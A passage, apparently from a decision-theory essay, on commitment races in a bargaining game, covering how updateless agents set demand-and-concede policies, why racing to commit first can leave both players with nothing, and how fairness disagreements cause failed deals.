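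The player who commits doesn't have to act earlier, because an opponent that can predict its choice is in the same position as one that has seen it. A $9 rock predicts nothing, but it gets $9 from any agent that predicts it and then gives the best reply. A program that names 9 without reading its opponent's code has the same advantage. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argued that contests of this kind are about who goes first, in the sense of making a credible commitment, but the commenter's summary, "the better predictor wins", is misleading here.

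The agent gets less because others expect it to use what it learns, not because of the learning itself. It could instead choose a policy before it looks, as an updateless agent would. If it follows Yudkowsky's policy of giving in to a demand for $9 only 55% of the time, a player who knows this has no reason to commit to that demand, so the agent can safely look.

This works only if the other player learns of the policy before committing. If the other player has already committed without knowing the policy, it cannot deter them and only costs the agent money. Two updateless agents can also race to commit first, since each would like the other to choose its policy in response. If both settle early on "name 9 whatever the other does", they get nothing.

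Agents that choose more moderate policies can still lose money if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose one player insists on $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair and gives in to a demand for $6 about 83% of the time. They fail to agree in the remaining 17% of games, much less than the 64% in the race, but each must have chosen its policy before learning what the other thought was fair.

A player that wants to commit before it can predict its opponent has a reason to commit before thinking much about anything. As in policy selection, its choice will then rest on early beliefs that may be poor. It may threaten a player who can't give way, or hold out for a share that nobody would agree to give it. If it thinks longer, it may choose a better policy, but it may also work out that its opponent has already committed.
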